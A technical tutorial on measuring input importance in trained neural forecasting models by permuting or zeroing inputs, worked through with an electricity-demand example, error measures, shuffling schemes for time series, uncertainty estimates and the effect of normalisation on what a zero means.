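# Permuting or zeroing inputs to measure their importance in a trained neural forecasting model

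## What a forecasting model takes in, and what "importance" can mean

Permutation importance and zeroing importance measure how much a trained forecasting model relies on each input. To compute either one, an analyst alters a single input, leaves the model and the other inputs unchanged, reruns the forecasts and records how much worse they are. Permutation shuffles the input's values between forecast cases, while zeroing sets them all to zero. Neither method requires looking inside the model, which is much of their appeal for neural networks, since a network doesn't have a short list of coefficients to read as a linear regression does.

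Transformers, a common network design in recent forecasting work, compute attention weights, which set how strongly one part of the input feeds into the processing of another. *Short-Term Solar Proton Event Prediction with Energetic Electrons* (2026), which compares a transformer with an ensemble of decision trees, does not use these weights to measure importance because they do not directly measure predictive contribution. It instead shuffles the inputs of both models, which gives scores that can be compared between them.

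### The data

In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) test a family of pretrained forecasting networks on hourly electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria. The networks forecast the next 24 hours from past demand, temperature and a public-holiday indicator. Our example adds the hour of day as an input and gives the model one week (168 hours) of history, the same window as in *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026).

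Each case pairs a 168-hour window of history with the 24 hours of demand that followed it. The window has five channels: demand, temperature, the holiday flag, and two for the hour of day. Forecasters usually code the hour as a sine and a cosine so that 23:00 and midnight have similar values. Each window contains 840 numbers (5 channels × 168 hours). With 62 test days, the whole input is an array of 62 cases by 5 channels by 168 time steps.

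A covariate is any input other than the past values of the series being forecast. A past covariate stops when the forecast starts, while a known-future covariate also covers the hours ahead. The calendar is fully known in advance, but the Victoria benchmark also treats temperature as known, giving the model the actual temperature for the day it is forecasting. A grid operator would have only a weather forecast, so an importance score for temperature from this benchmark probably overstates how much temperature would matter in practice.

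A lag is the number of steps between an observed value and the forecast. Some models receive a few chosen lags as separate inputs. For example, *Delta-Based Target Reformulation for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting* (2026) includes demand one hour, 24 hours and 168 hours earlier. Studies differ in what they count as one input. *TempShap* (2026), a method for locating importance in time, counts each combination of channel and lag separately, which would give 840 inputs here. The solar study counts a channel's whole series as one input. Below, "input" means a whole channel unless a lag is named.

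Before training, forecasters usually standardise each continuous channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If Victoria's temperature averages 15°C with a standard deviation of 6°C, a reading of 27°C becomes 2 and a reading of 15°C becomes 0. The mean and standard deviation should come from the training data only, as in *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting*, because otherwise information from the test period leaks into the inputs.

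The test period should be a stretch of time that the model never saw in training, normally a later one, because importance scores from days it has partly memorised are poor evidence of what it relies on for new ones. The Victoria benchmark's original test days fell in 2014, and Meyer and colleagues point out that a public training collection used for many pretrained models contains the 2014 series twice. When they reran the test on late 2024, the average error of their smaller model rose from 144 to 380 megawatts (MW). Part of that rise is unrelated to leakage, because 2024 was harder to forecast. Repeating the previous day's demand gave an error of 331 MW in 2014 and 615 MW in 2024. But the model's error grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with only 1.9 for this naive forecast.

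### Measuring error

Analysts usually measure forecast error by averaging either the absolute error (the size of each miss) or the squared error (its square) over all forecast hours. Squared error gives large misses much more weight, which can reverse a ranking of inputs. Suppose a model misses by 100 MW in each of four hours. Permuting or zeroing input A raises every miss to 200 MW, while doing the same to input B raises one miss to 400 MW and leaves the other three unchanged. Input A ranks higher by mean absolute error (200 MW against 175 MW), but input B ranks higher by mean squared error (47,500 MW² against 40,000 MW²).

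| | Mean absolute error (MW) | Rise | Mean squared error (MW²) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 100 | – | 10,000 | – |
| A spoiled | 200 | 100 | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| B spoiled | 175 | 75 | 47,500 | 37,500 |

Input A is more important by absolute error, and input B by squared error. An input that matters on a few extreme days, as temperature may in a heatwave, tends to resemble B. It is sensible to measure importance with the same error measure that will be used to judge the forecasts.

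### One formula for both methods

For a fixed model $f$, the importance of input $j$ is the average error with $j$ replaced, minus the average error with the original inputs:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(y_n, f(\tilde{x}_n^{(j)})\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(y_n, f(x_n)\big)$$

In the formula, $N$ is the number of cases, $x_n$ the inputs of case $n$, $y_n$ the demand that followed, $L$ the error measure, and $\tilde{x}_n^{(j)}$ the same inputs with channel $j$ replaced. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) defines permutation importance this way, with channel $j$ of each case taken from a randomly chosen case. If channel $j$ is replaced with zeros instead, the same formula gives zeroing importance.

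If the model's error is 380 MW with the original inputs and 475 MW with temperature replaced, temperature's importance score is the difference, 95 MW. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) prefer the ratio of the two errors, which is 1.25 here. For one model on one test set, the ratio and the difference always rank inputs in the same order because the original error is the same for every input.

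Scores can also be negative. If replacing the holiday flag lowers the error from 380 to 372 MW, its score is −8 MW. That may be chance, or the model may have learned a holiday pattern that does not hold in the test period. Some published scores omit the sign. *Parameters Overshadowed by Price Lags* (2026), a study of Texas electricity prices, converts scores to shares by dividing each score's absolute value by the sum of absolute values. This gives an input with −8 MW the same share as one with +8 MW, so the raw scores are worth reporting too.

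### Where the two methods come from

Leo Breiman introduced the shuffling measure in 2001 for random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. Each tree is fitted to a random subset of the data, so Breiman could shuffle a variable in the remaining cases and measure how much worse the predictions became. Fisher and colleagues note that neural network researchers had tried something similar in the late 1990s by adding noise to inputs. Zeroing comes from image recognition, where Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus (2014) covered one patch of a picture at a time and watched how the network's output for the correct class changed, a technique now called occlusion.

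*Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) puts Breiman's test, occlusion and two dozen other methods into one framework. It describes each method as a way of simulating the removal of inputs, defined by three choices: how to remove an input, which model behaviour to examine, and how to summarise the effect. Breiman's test replaces the removed input with values from its own distribution and measures the effect on the error over a whole dataset. Occlusion replaces the input with zeros and measures the effect on a single prediction. Both summarise the effect by removing one input at a time.

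Zeroing importance for a forecaster thus removes an input as occlusion does and measures the change in average error as Breiman did. None of the 26 methods in the framework's table has exactly this combination. The closest is CXPlain, which also inserts zeros but records the change in error for one case. Averaging that change over all cases gives the formula above. The framework allows any mixture of its three choices, so this combination is legitimate, but it means that findings about occlusion in images may not carry over to average forecast error.

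### Three questions behind one word

"How important is temperature?" can mean at least three things:

- How much does this particular model rely on temperature for its accuracy?
- How much accuracy would the forecaster lose if temperature data stopped arriving and someone trained a new model without them?
- Does temperature cause demand to change?

The answers can be completely different. Suppose the model receives temperature readings from two weather stations, one at the airport and one in the city, that always agree to within a tenth of a degree, and training happens to put all the weight on the airport reading. Shuffling the airport channel then makes the forecasts much worse, while shuffling the city channel has no effect, so the airport reading scores high on reliance. It scores close to zero on accuracy lost after retraining, because a new model trained without it would use the city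 channel and forecast about as well as before. It scores zero on cause, because heating the airport thermometer would not change demand.

Permutation and zeroing measure how much a trained model relies on an input by holding the model fixed and observing what happens when the input is changed. Fisher and colleagues call this "model reliance". They distinguish it from "algorithm reliance", which compares two models, one trained with the input and one without, reasoning that a number computed from two models does not measure how much either one relies on an input. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for importance scores, similarly distinguish an input's importance to a fitted model from its importance to the learning procedure that produced the model.

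Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish an input that never changes a model's output from one whose absence doesn't reduce accuracy. A model may rely on the holiday flag, in the sense that the flag changes its forecast substantially, without being more accurate for it. Its error then barely rises when an analyst permutes or zeroes the flag. A score near zero therefore means that the input does not improve accuracy on these test days, which is a weaker claim than that it never affects the forecast.

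Pretrained forecasters make the distinction between reliance and retraining slightly less clear. The networks that Meyer and colleagues describe accept any number of covariates, including none, so an analyst can drop one without training anything. On German day-ahead electricity prices, supplying the grid operator's forecasts of load and of wind and solar generation cut the error by 51% compared with leaving them out. Scrambling the hours of those two covariates still gave better forecasts than omitting them. They attribute this to the information that scrambled values still carry about the general level. So even for a single fixed model, "without the input" can mean different things, and a score depends on what replaces the input.

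Neither permuting nor zeroing an input can establish whether it causes the outcome. Yesterday's demand is an excellent predictor of today's, largely because the same weather and habits affect both, so a model can rely on it heavily without any causal link between the two days. A true cause can also score low because a lagged series already carries its effect. *Parameters Overshadowed by Price Lags* looks for this pattern by comparing price models with and without past prices. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) adds the standard warning that, in observational data, a variable in the model can pick up the effect of one that was left out.

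Raskutti and colleagues prove that if an experimenter assigns an input's values at random, the input is statistically unrelated to the outcome exactly when it has no causal effect on it. A retailer who randomises discounts could use that result, but a forecaster can't randomise the weather. *Causal Feature Selection for Weather-Driven Residential Load Forecasting* (2025) assumes that weather is a cause of demand before any model is fitted. That assumption is reasonable, but an importance score could not have established it.

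### Marginal and conditional distributions

Two terms from statistics help describe the values that replace an input. The marginal distribution of temperature describes how often each temperature occurs in the data, whatever the hour. The conditional distribution of temperature given the hour describes how often each temperature occurs at that hour.

Suppose there are just four forecasts. Two start at 4 a.m., with temperatures of 10°C and 14°C, and two start at 4 p.m., with temperatures of 24°C and 32°C. The marginal distribution of temperature contains all four values and has a mean of 20°C. The conditional distribution for a 4 a.m. start contains only 10°C and 14°C.

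Shuffling draws from the marginal distribution, so half the time a 4 a.m. case receives an afternoon temperature. Zeroing the standardised temperature gives every case 20°C, which occurs at neither hour in these data. Drawing from the conditional distribution would only exchange 10°C with 14°C, or 24°C with 32°C. As Burk and colleagues put it, ordinary shuffling breaks the input's link with the other inputs as well as with the outcome.

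How serious this is depends on the forecasting schedule. If every forecast starts at midnight and the analyst swaps whole windows, the hours stay aligned, so night hours never get afternoon temperatures. But a January day can still get July temperatures alongside a demand history from a hot week.

Permutation importance does not measure how well an input predicts the outcome by itself, even though the replacement values are drawn from that input's marginal distribution. *Null importance* gives an example with two fair coins, where the outcome is 1 when exactly one of them shows heads. Either coin alone carries no information about the outcome. A model that receives both is always right, and shuffling either coin makes it wrong half the time.

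## How to shuffle an input of a forecaster

Permutation importance requires a trained model, a set of test cases with known outcomes and an error measure. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the manual of a widely used Python library, gives the procedure for ordinary tables, in which each input is one number per case. The steps for a forecaster are the same:

1. Run the model on the test cases and record its average error.
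2. Shuffle one input between the cases, leaving the other inputs and the outcomes in place.
3. Run the model on the altered cases and record the error again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with R different random orders and average the R errors.
5. Subtract the original error from this average, or divide the average by it.
6. Restore the input and move on to the next one.

Weather researchers often divide the rise in error by the original error, so a rise of 95 MW on an error of 380 MW becomes 25%. Schulz and Lerch (2021), in *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, apply the procedure to forecasts that give a probability distribution. They measure error with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the forecast distribution with the observed value and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

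A ratio below 1 corresponds to a negative difference. Fisher and colleagues show that in many such cases another model is at least as accurate and has a ratio of exactly 1. A ratio clearly below 1 therefore suggests that the model uses the input badly.

### Four cases by hand

Suppose an input x takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four test cases, the outcome is always y = 2x, and the model has learned this rule perfectly. Its original error is 0. Shuffling x into the order 3, 1, 4, 2 gives:

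| Case | Original x | Outcome y | Shuffled x | Forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 16 |

The mean squared error is 40/4 = 10, so the importance score is 10. The ratio is undefined here because the original error is zero.

Shuffling the values into the order 2, 1, 4, 3 instead gives a score of 4, the reversed order 4, 3, 2, 1 gives 20, and a shuffle that leaves every value in place gives 0. Across all 24 orders, each case receives each of the four values equally often. Case 1 then has squared errors of 0, 4, 16 and 36, which average 14. Case 4 also averages 14, while cases 2 and 3 average 6 each, so the overall average is again 10. The procedure repeats the shuffle because a single one can give a score anywhere from 0 to 20.

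The score also depends on how widely the input varies in the test data. If the test set held only x = 2 and x = 3, the same perfect model would score 2 instead of 10. Temperature will usually look less important when the same forecaster is tested on mild spring days than on a full year.

### Why the cases should be held out

The test cases should come from days the model never saw in training, because a useless input can seem important on the training data. If the Victoria demand model had an extra channel of random numbers, a large network might learn to recognise individual training days by those numbers, and shuffling them would then raise the training error. On new days the random numbers carry no information, so shuffling them would barely change the average error. The scikit-learn documentation recommends held-out data for finding the inputs that help a model generalise, and notes that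 an input which matters only on the training data may be a cause of overfitting.

The manual also warns that an input with a low score in a bad model could be very important in a good one. So it is worth first checking that the forecaster beats a simple rule. The Victoria model, for example, beats a forecast that repeats the previous day's demand.

### What to shuffle when the input is a series

In a table, each input is a single number per case, so shuffling it can only mean moving those numbers between cases. In our example, the temperature input of each case is 168 numbers in a fixed order, and we can shuffle it in at least four ways.

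| What moves | What survives | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| The whole series, between cases | The shape of the series, hour by hour | Reliance on the channel as a whole |
| One stretch of lags, between cases | The shape inside the stretch, and the rest of the channel | Reliance on that part of the history |
| A single time step, between cases | Every other reading, including the neighbouring hours | Reliance on that exact lag when its neighbours are intact |
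| The order of the hours, inside each case | The case's own values, and so their mean and range | Reliance on when the values occurred |

Swapping an input series between cases and reordering the readings within each case can give opposite answers about the input's importance. Suppose one case has temperatures of 10, 12 and 14°C, and another has 20, 22 and 24°C. If a model forecasts from the mean of the three readings (12 or 22), swapping the series changes that mean by 10 degrees, but reordering the readings has no effect. If a model instead forecasts from the warming between the first and last readings, which is 4 degrees in both cases, the swap has no effect, but reversing the order changes the warming from 4 to −4 degrees.

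Swapping whole series between cases is the natural default for testing whether a model relies on an input such as temperature. Gaps in the data can complicate this. *Short-Term Solar Proton Event Prediction with Energetic Electrons*, for example, fills longer gaps in its electron measurements with the training mean and gives the model a separate flag that marks when an instrument's data are missing. An analyst should swap the measurements and the flag together, because otherwise some cases will combine real readings with a flag for missing data.

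Swapping an input's whole series between cases can fail to detect that the model relies on it. If every forecast starts at midnight, the two hour-of-day channels are identical in every case, so swapping them changes nothing and their score is zero even if the model relies on them heavily. Reordering the hours inside each case would reveal that reliance. The holiday flag has a milder version of the same problem because most cases contain no holiday, so most swaps exchange one row of zeros for another.

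Shuffling one range of lags at a time shows which part of the history holds the useful information. *Explainable Deep Learning for Probabilistic Nowcasting of Radar Reflectivity in Tornadic Storms* (Erickson, McGovern and Hill, 2026) describes a network trained to forecast radar images for the half hour after a tornado forms. Its inputs are 15 radar images from the preceding half hour and ten variables from a weather model. Erickson, McGovern and Hill shuffled the images in groups by age. Shuffling the newest group, from 2 to 10 minutes before the tornado, raised the loss about seven times as much as shuffling either of the next two most important groups, one of which held the images from 10 to 20 minutes before.

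Importance scores for single time steps are harder to interpret. The temperature at 3 p.m. is close to the average of the readings at 2 and 4 p.m., so a model can often do without it, and the 3 p.m. reading may score low even if the afternoon's temperatures matter a lot together. Shuffling a single step also puts a jump into a smooth curve, and the network's response to that jump may have little to do with its normal behaviour.

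An analyst can also reverse the test by scrambling everything except one stretch of the input. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (Csaky, 2023) does this with models that use magnetic recordings of the brain to identify which picture a person is looking at. Scrambling the data outside a 100-millisecond window shows how well the model can do with that window alone. For the demand model, an analyst could scramble the oldest 144 hours and keep the last 24.

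Csaky shuffles values within a single recording, and moves them between channels when testing time windows. This is reasonable for brain sensors that measure similar quantities. In a demand forecaster, moving values between channels would put temperatures into the holiday flag, so moving values between cases is better.

### Cut the windows first, then shuffle

Forecasting software usually stores each channel as one long column and cuts it into overlapping windows. Shuffling the column before this step differs from shuffling the windows after it.

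Six hourly temperatures of 10, 11, 12, 20, 21 and 22°C can be cut into four overlapping three-hour windows, with means of 11, 14.3, 17.7 and 21°C. Shuffling these windows between cases gives every case a real stretch of weather from another time. If the analyst instead shuffles the hourly values before cutting the windows, into 21, 10, 20, 12, 22, 11, the windows become (21, 10, 20), (10, 20, 12), (20, 12, 22) and (12, 22, 11), with means of 17, 14, 18 and 15°C. None of these windows looks like real weather, and their means are closer together than before.

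The second effect becomes extreme with long windows. If hourly temperature has a standard deviation of 6°C, the mean of 168 hours drawn at random has a standard deviation of only about 0.5°C. A model that uses the week's average temperature therefore receives almost the same value in every case, while a model that uses the latest hour receives random values from the full range. The early shuffle acts like replacement by the mean for the first model and like an ordinary shuffle for the second.

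Shuffling the past demand column before cutting it into windows is a mistake. The outcomes come from the same column, so the shuffle also scrambles the 24 hours to be forecast, and the resulting error measures how well the model predicts noise.

Published descriptions can leave the shuffling method unclear. *Deep Learning Multi-Horizon Irradiance Nowcasting* (2026), which forecasts sunlight a few minutes ahead, shuffles each input "along the time axis" and reports the rise in mean absolute error. On its own, "along the time axis" could mean shuffling the raw column, swapping windows between cases or reordering the values inside each window. Anyone who reports permutation scores for a forecaster should state which method they used.

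### Searching for the window that matters

An analyst who doesn't know in advance which stretch of lags to test can search for it. Sood and Craven (2022), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, present a method called TIME that does this in three stages for each input:

1. Swap the whole series between cases to get the input's overall score.
2. Find the longest stretch at the start of the window, and the longest at the end, that can each be swapped at almost no cost. What remains in the middle is the important window.
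3. Reorder the values inside the important window to find out whether their order matters.

An outer stretch's score counts as negligible if it is less than (1 − γ)/2 of the overall score, where γ is a setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and an overall score of 95 MW for temperature, the limit is 5%, or 4.75 MW. The search starts with the first half of the series. It shortens the stretch if the score is too high and lengthens it if the score is below the limit, halving the range of possible lengths each time.

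Each stage ends with a significance test. If b of the R shuffles give an average error no higher than the original, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With 50 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. In the four-case example, none of the 23 other orders matches the original error of 0, so p = 1/24, or about 0.04. TIME tests an input's window only if the input passes the overall test, and tests the order only if the window passes. It also limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are wrong, by adjusting for the number of tests.

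Sood and Craven tested TIME on 100 artificial datasets with ten inputs each, of which the model used five. TIME found 93% of the relevant inputs, and about 4% of the inputs it reported were irrelevant. Shuffling single time steps found 84% of the relevant inputs, and 16% of those it reported were irrelevant. The comparison favours TIME somewhat, because each relevant input in the artificial models acted through one continuous window, the pattern TIME is designed to find.

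They also examined a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care from 76 inputs over 48 hours. TIME selected 31 inputs, with windows almost always near the end of the 48 hours. They computed the importance scores on validation data and kept the test set for checking the result, which is sensible when scores guide the choice of inputs. A network retrained on only the selected inputs and windows scored 0.835 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance), against 0.838 for the original. An equally large selection based on single time steps scored 0.837, but it was scattered over 225 separate stretches instead of 31. So on real data, TIME gave a simpler description of what the model uses but did not make the selection more accurate.

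TIME assumes that each input has a single important window, which causes trouble in forecasting. A demand model may rely on demand 24 hours ago and 168 hours ago and on little in between. Sood and Craven note that in such cases TIME reports one long window containing both, which here would be nearly the whole week.

Shuffling single days also distorts the significance test, which treats the cases as interchangeable. That is roughly true of different patients, but consecutive days resemble each other. If temperature and demand both drift slowly through the test period, they can line up by chance. Shuffled days almost never line up this way, so the p-value comes out too small. Shuffling whole weeks instead keeps most of the drift and makes the test more reliable.

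### Shuffling across days, stations and ensemble members

Some forecasters make predictions for many places at once, which adds another choice about how to shuffle. In *Graph Neural Networks and Spatial Information Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts*, Feik, Lerch and Stühmer (2024) train a network to correct temperature forecasts at 122 European weather stations. Its inputs come from an ensemble, a set of runs of the same weather model from slightly different starting conditions, so each input has a value for every day, station and ensemble member.

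They shuffle in two steps. They first exchange whole days, so that all of a variable's values for 3 March might come from 19 August. Within each day, they then shuffle the values across stations and members together. In symbols, the value for day $t$, station $s$ and member $n$ becomes

$$x_{t,s,n} \;\rightarrow\; x_{\pi(t),\,\pi_t(s,n)}$$

where $\pi$ reorders the days and $\pi_t$ is a separate reordering of stations and members for each day.

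Exchanging only the days would give a station's altitude and identity number an importance of exactly zero, because they are the same every day. The same would happen to the hour of day in forecasts that always start at midnight. Shuffling everything in one step would make some station numbers appear too often on a given day and others not at all. With two steps, each number appears as often as it should. Station identity and altitude are the most important inputs after four temperature variables, and these six together account for roughly 80% of the total importance.

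In *Postprocessing of Ensemble Weather Forecasts Using Permutation-invariant Neural Networks*, Höhlein, Schulz and colleagues (2023) worked on forecasts of wind gusts and temperature. They exchanged a variable's whole ensemble between cases and compared two ways of assigning the new values to members. The first assigned them at random. The second kept the ranking, so the member that had the highest value before also received the highest new value, which preserves some of the variable's relation to the other variables. The scores barely differed between the two methods.

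Shuffling can also isolate one property of an input. Höhlein and colleagues sorted the cases into 100 groups with similar ensemble means and shuffled only within each group, which destroys the details of the ensemble but roughly preserves its mean. The models kept almost all their accuracy when many of the supporting variables were shuffled this way, but lost more when the main input was shuffled, such as the forecast gust speed in the gust models, so they were using more than its mean. A demand analyst could test whether a model uses the daily pattern of temperature or just its general level by swapping temperatures only between weeks with similar averages.

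### Error bars when days resemble each other

A permutation score varies with the random order of the shuffle, the training run that produced the model and the choice of test days. Published error bars often cover only one of these. scikit-learn reports the spread over repeated shuffles of one trained model, and Erickson and colleagues also compute their error bars from repeated shuffles. Feik and colleagues report the spread over ten training runs. Neither kind of error bar measures how much the score might change with different test days, and more shuffles won't reduce that uncertainty.

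The importance score is the mean rise in error across test days, with each day's rise averaged over the shuffles. The variation between days can be used to estimate the score's uncertainty. Suppose the score for temperature is 95 MW over 62 days, with a standard deviation of 126 MW between days. If the days were independent, the standard error would be 126/√62 = 16 MW, and an approximate 95% interval would run from 63 to 127 MW.

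Days are rarely independent, because a heatwave or a holiday week affects several in a row. If $\rho_k$ is the correlation between daily rises $k$ days apart, the standard error grows by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1 + 2(\rho_1 + \rho_2 + \rho_3 + \dots)}$$

With correlations of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, the sum in brackets is 1 and the factor is √3. The 62 days then give about as much information as 21 independent days, so the standard error becomes 28 MW and the interval becomes 40 to 150 MW.

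Making a new forecast every hour does not solve this, because the resulting 1,488 cases would cover the same two months of weather as the original 62. The formula for independent cases would still give a standard error almost five times smaller.

A block bootstrap avoids estimating the correlations. The analyst draws nine blocks of seven consecutive days at random, allowing repeats, trims the 63 days to 62 and averages their daily rises. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages gives the interval. The blocks need to be long enough to contain most of the dependence between days. With only about nine weeks of data, the interval is rough, and it does not account for seasons missing from the test period.

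The Diebold–Mariano test, a standard way to compare two sets of forecasts, can compare forecasts made from original and shuffled inputs. Feik and colleagues use the test to compare models, and their formula omits the terms for correlation between days. Those terms matter more as forecasts reach further ahead. For example, two five-day forecasts issued a day apart share four days of weather that neither could foresee, so their errors tend to be similar.

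A day-by-day comparison is a better test of whether temperature ranks above the holiday flag than checking whether their intervals overlap. It subtracts one input's rise in error from the other's on each day and puts the error bar on the average difference. A day that is hard to forecast often raises both scores, and the subtraction removes much of that shared variation.

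## How to zero an input, and what zero stands for

Zeroing importance follows the same procedure as permutation importance, except that the analyst sets the input to zero in every case and at every time step instead of shuffling it. The score is again the rise in error. One run per input is enough because zeroing involves no randomness. The uncertainty from having only 62 test days remains, and the block bootstrap estimates it as before.

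If the channel is a known-future covariate, zeroing every time step includes zeroing the hours ahead. Zeroing only the 168 past hours of temperature would leave tomorrow's temperatures in place, and the demand forecast may depend most on those.

Covert and colleagues write zeroing as $F(x_S) = f(x_S, 0)$, where $x_S$ denotes the remaining inputs. They require that the result no longer depend on the removed input's original values. Any constant, including zero, meets this requirement. In *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026) call the usual treatment of removed inputs in time-series work "largely heuristic". They give zeros, overall means and draws from the marginal distribution as examples, and warn that the choice of replacement can substantially change an input's measured relevance.

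### How the constant changes the score

In the four-case example, where the model forecasts 2x perfectly, replacing x with its mean of 2.5 makes every forecast 5, while replacing it with a raw zero makes every forecast 0.

| Case | Outcome y | Squared error with x = 2.5 | Squared error with x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 36 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 64 |
| Mean | | 5 | 30 |

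The score is 5 with the mean and 30 with zero, for the same model and the same data. For a linear model with coefficient $\beta$ on the input, replacing the input with a constant $c$ raises the mean squared error by

$$\beta^2\left[\sigma^2 + (\mu - c)^2\right]$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the input's mean and standard deviation in the test data. This assumes that the model's errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the input. The first term measures the variation that the model has lost. The second depends on how far the constant lies from the input's average, which has little to do with how useful the input is.

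Suppose a linear model adds 1 MW of demand per degree Celsius, in a place where temperature has a mean of 12°C and a standard deviation of 10°C. An analyst could fit the same model to temperatures in Celsius, Fahrenheit or kelvin and get identical forecasts, but zeroing the temperature would give a different importance score in each unit.

| Replacement | Equivalent in °C | Score (MW²) |
|---|---|---|
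| Mean, in any unit | 12 | 100 |
| Zero in Celsius | 0 | 244 |
| Zero in Fahrenheit | −17.8 | 987 |
| Zero in kelvin | −273.15 | about 81,400 |

The choice of unit can also reorder the inputs. If wind speed scores 150 MW², temperature ranks below it when the analyst inserts the mean temperature and above it when the analyst inserts 0°C. Also, nothing in a neural network's training determines how it responds to a week of temperatures at absolute zero.

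### Where in the pipeline the zero goes in

Most forecasting pipelines prepare their inputs in several steps, and a zero means something different after each one. In the temperature example, a zero in the raw Celsius column becomes (0 − 12)/10 = −1.2 when standardised, while a zero inserted after standardisation stands for 12°C.

That 12°C is the training mean, so if the test period is a summer with an average of 17°C and the same spread, the standardised zero lies 5 degrees below the test average and the score rises from 100 to 125 MW². *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (2026) describes the underlying limitation that the training mean and standard deviation stop being the right ones when the data shift.

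Taking the logarithm of an input before standardising it also changes what zero stands for. Suppose the training data are electricity prices of 10, 10, 10 and 1,000 dollars. Their mean is 257.50 dollars, but a standardised zero stands for about 32 dollars, the price whose logarithm equals the mean of the logarithms.

Even when zero stands for the correct mean, zeroing an input over many time steps produces an unusual series, although each value is ordinary. For example, if the mean temperature is 12°C, setting standardised temperature to zero for a whole week gives the network 12°C at both noon and midnight, with no daily cycle.

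#### Models that normalise each window

Many recent forecasters also rescale every window by its own mean and standard deviation, a step known as reversible instance normalisation (RevIN). *How Much Can Time-related Features Enhance Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) reports that almost all recent models use it. *FreDN* (2025) gives the full formulas. With $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ for the window's mean and standard deviation, $\epsilon$ for a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $a$ and $b$ for a learned scale and shift, the network receives

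$$\tilde{x} = a\,\frac{x-\mu_w}{\sqrt{\sigma_w^2+\epsilon}} + b$$

The model then converts the network's output $\tilde{y}$ back to the original scale:

$$\hat{y} = \sqrt{\sigma_w^2+\epsilon}\;\frac{\tilde{y}-b}{a} + \mu_w$$

Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and one week of past demand has a mean of 5,000 MW and a standard deviation of 800 MW. Zeroing this history after normalisation gives the network a flat series at the week's mean. If the network then outputs 0.5 for some hour, the forecast is 5,000 + 0.5 × 800 = 5,400 MW. The original mean and standard deviation still restore the level, so the score measures only how much the model relies on the shape of the week.

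Zeroing the raw history before normalisation gives a window with a mean of 0 and no variance. The network receives the same zeros and again outputs 0.5. But the model now multiplies that output by √ε, which is about 0.003 if ε is 0.00001, and adds a mean of 0, so the forecast is practically 0 MW.

| Where the zero goes in | What it stands for | Forecast for that hour |
|---|---|---|
| After window normalisation | This week's mean | 5,400 MW |
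| Before it, in raw megawatts | No demand all week | About 0 MW |
| Before it, but after standardisation with training statistics | The training mean, say 4,700 MW | About 4,700 MW |

Past demand could therefore look moderately or overwhelmingly important, depending on one line of code. If the learned shift $b$ is not zero, though, a zero inserted after normalisation stands for a value $-b/a$ standard deviations from the window's mean. *How Much Can Time-related Features Enhance Time Series Forecasting?* avoids this by using a simplified version without $a$ and $b$.

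A covariate such as temperature behaves differently, because the model doesn't use the covariate's mean to rescale the demand forecast. Any constant series, whether 0°C, 0 K or 12°C, becomes a row of zeros after window normalisation, so the choice of unit doesn't matter. But normalisation also removes the difference between a hot week and a cold one, so the score can only measure how much the model relies on temperature variation within the week.

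Zeroing part of a window before normalisation also changes the hours the analyst meant to leave alone. If the last 24 of the 168 demand values become 0 MW, the window's mean falls from 5,000 to about 4,290 MW and its standard deviation rises from 800 to about 1,900 MW. The network then receives different values for all 144 other hours. Inserting the zeros after normalisation is a safer way to test a stretch of lags in a model that normalises each window separately.

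### When zero means "missing"

Some forecasters use zero as a code for missing data. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, describe a pretrained forecaster that fills unknown values with zeros and marks them in a binary mask, a second row of numbers that records which values are available. The model's earlier technical report, *Chronos-2* (2025), gives the order of the steps:

1. Standardise each series, leaving missing values out of the mean and standard deviation.
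2. Apply the inverse hyperbolic sine, which pulls in extreme values and leaves 0 at 0.
3. Build the mask.
4. Replace the missing values with zeros.

If a temperature history averages 12°C, an observed reading of 12°C and a missing reading both become 0, and only the mask distinguishes them. An analyst who replaces a week of the prepared series with zeros and leaves the mask unchanged gives the network a week of observed 12°C readings. Marking that week as missing before step 1 produces the same zeros with a different mask, and the network may respond quite differently.

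Whether to mark zeroed values as missing depends on the purpose of the score. A grid operator who wants to know what happens when the weather feed fails should mark them as missing in the mask. The result is informative only if the training data contained similar gaps, since otherwise the changed mask is itself an unfamiliar input. An operator who wants to measure how much the model relies on the temperature values while the feed is working should leave the mask unchanged.

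Zeroing the raw temperature history is riskier if the analyst leaves the future temperatures in place. Chronos-2 normalises each series with statistics from its history, and a history of zeros has no variation from which to set a scale for the future temperatures.

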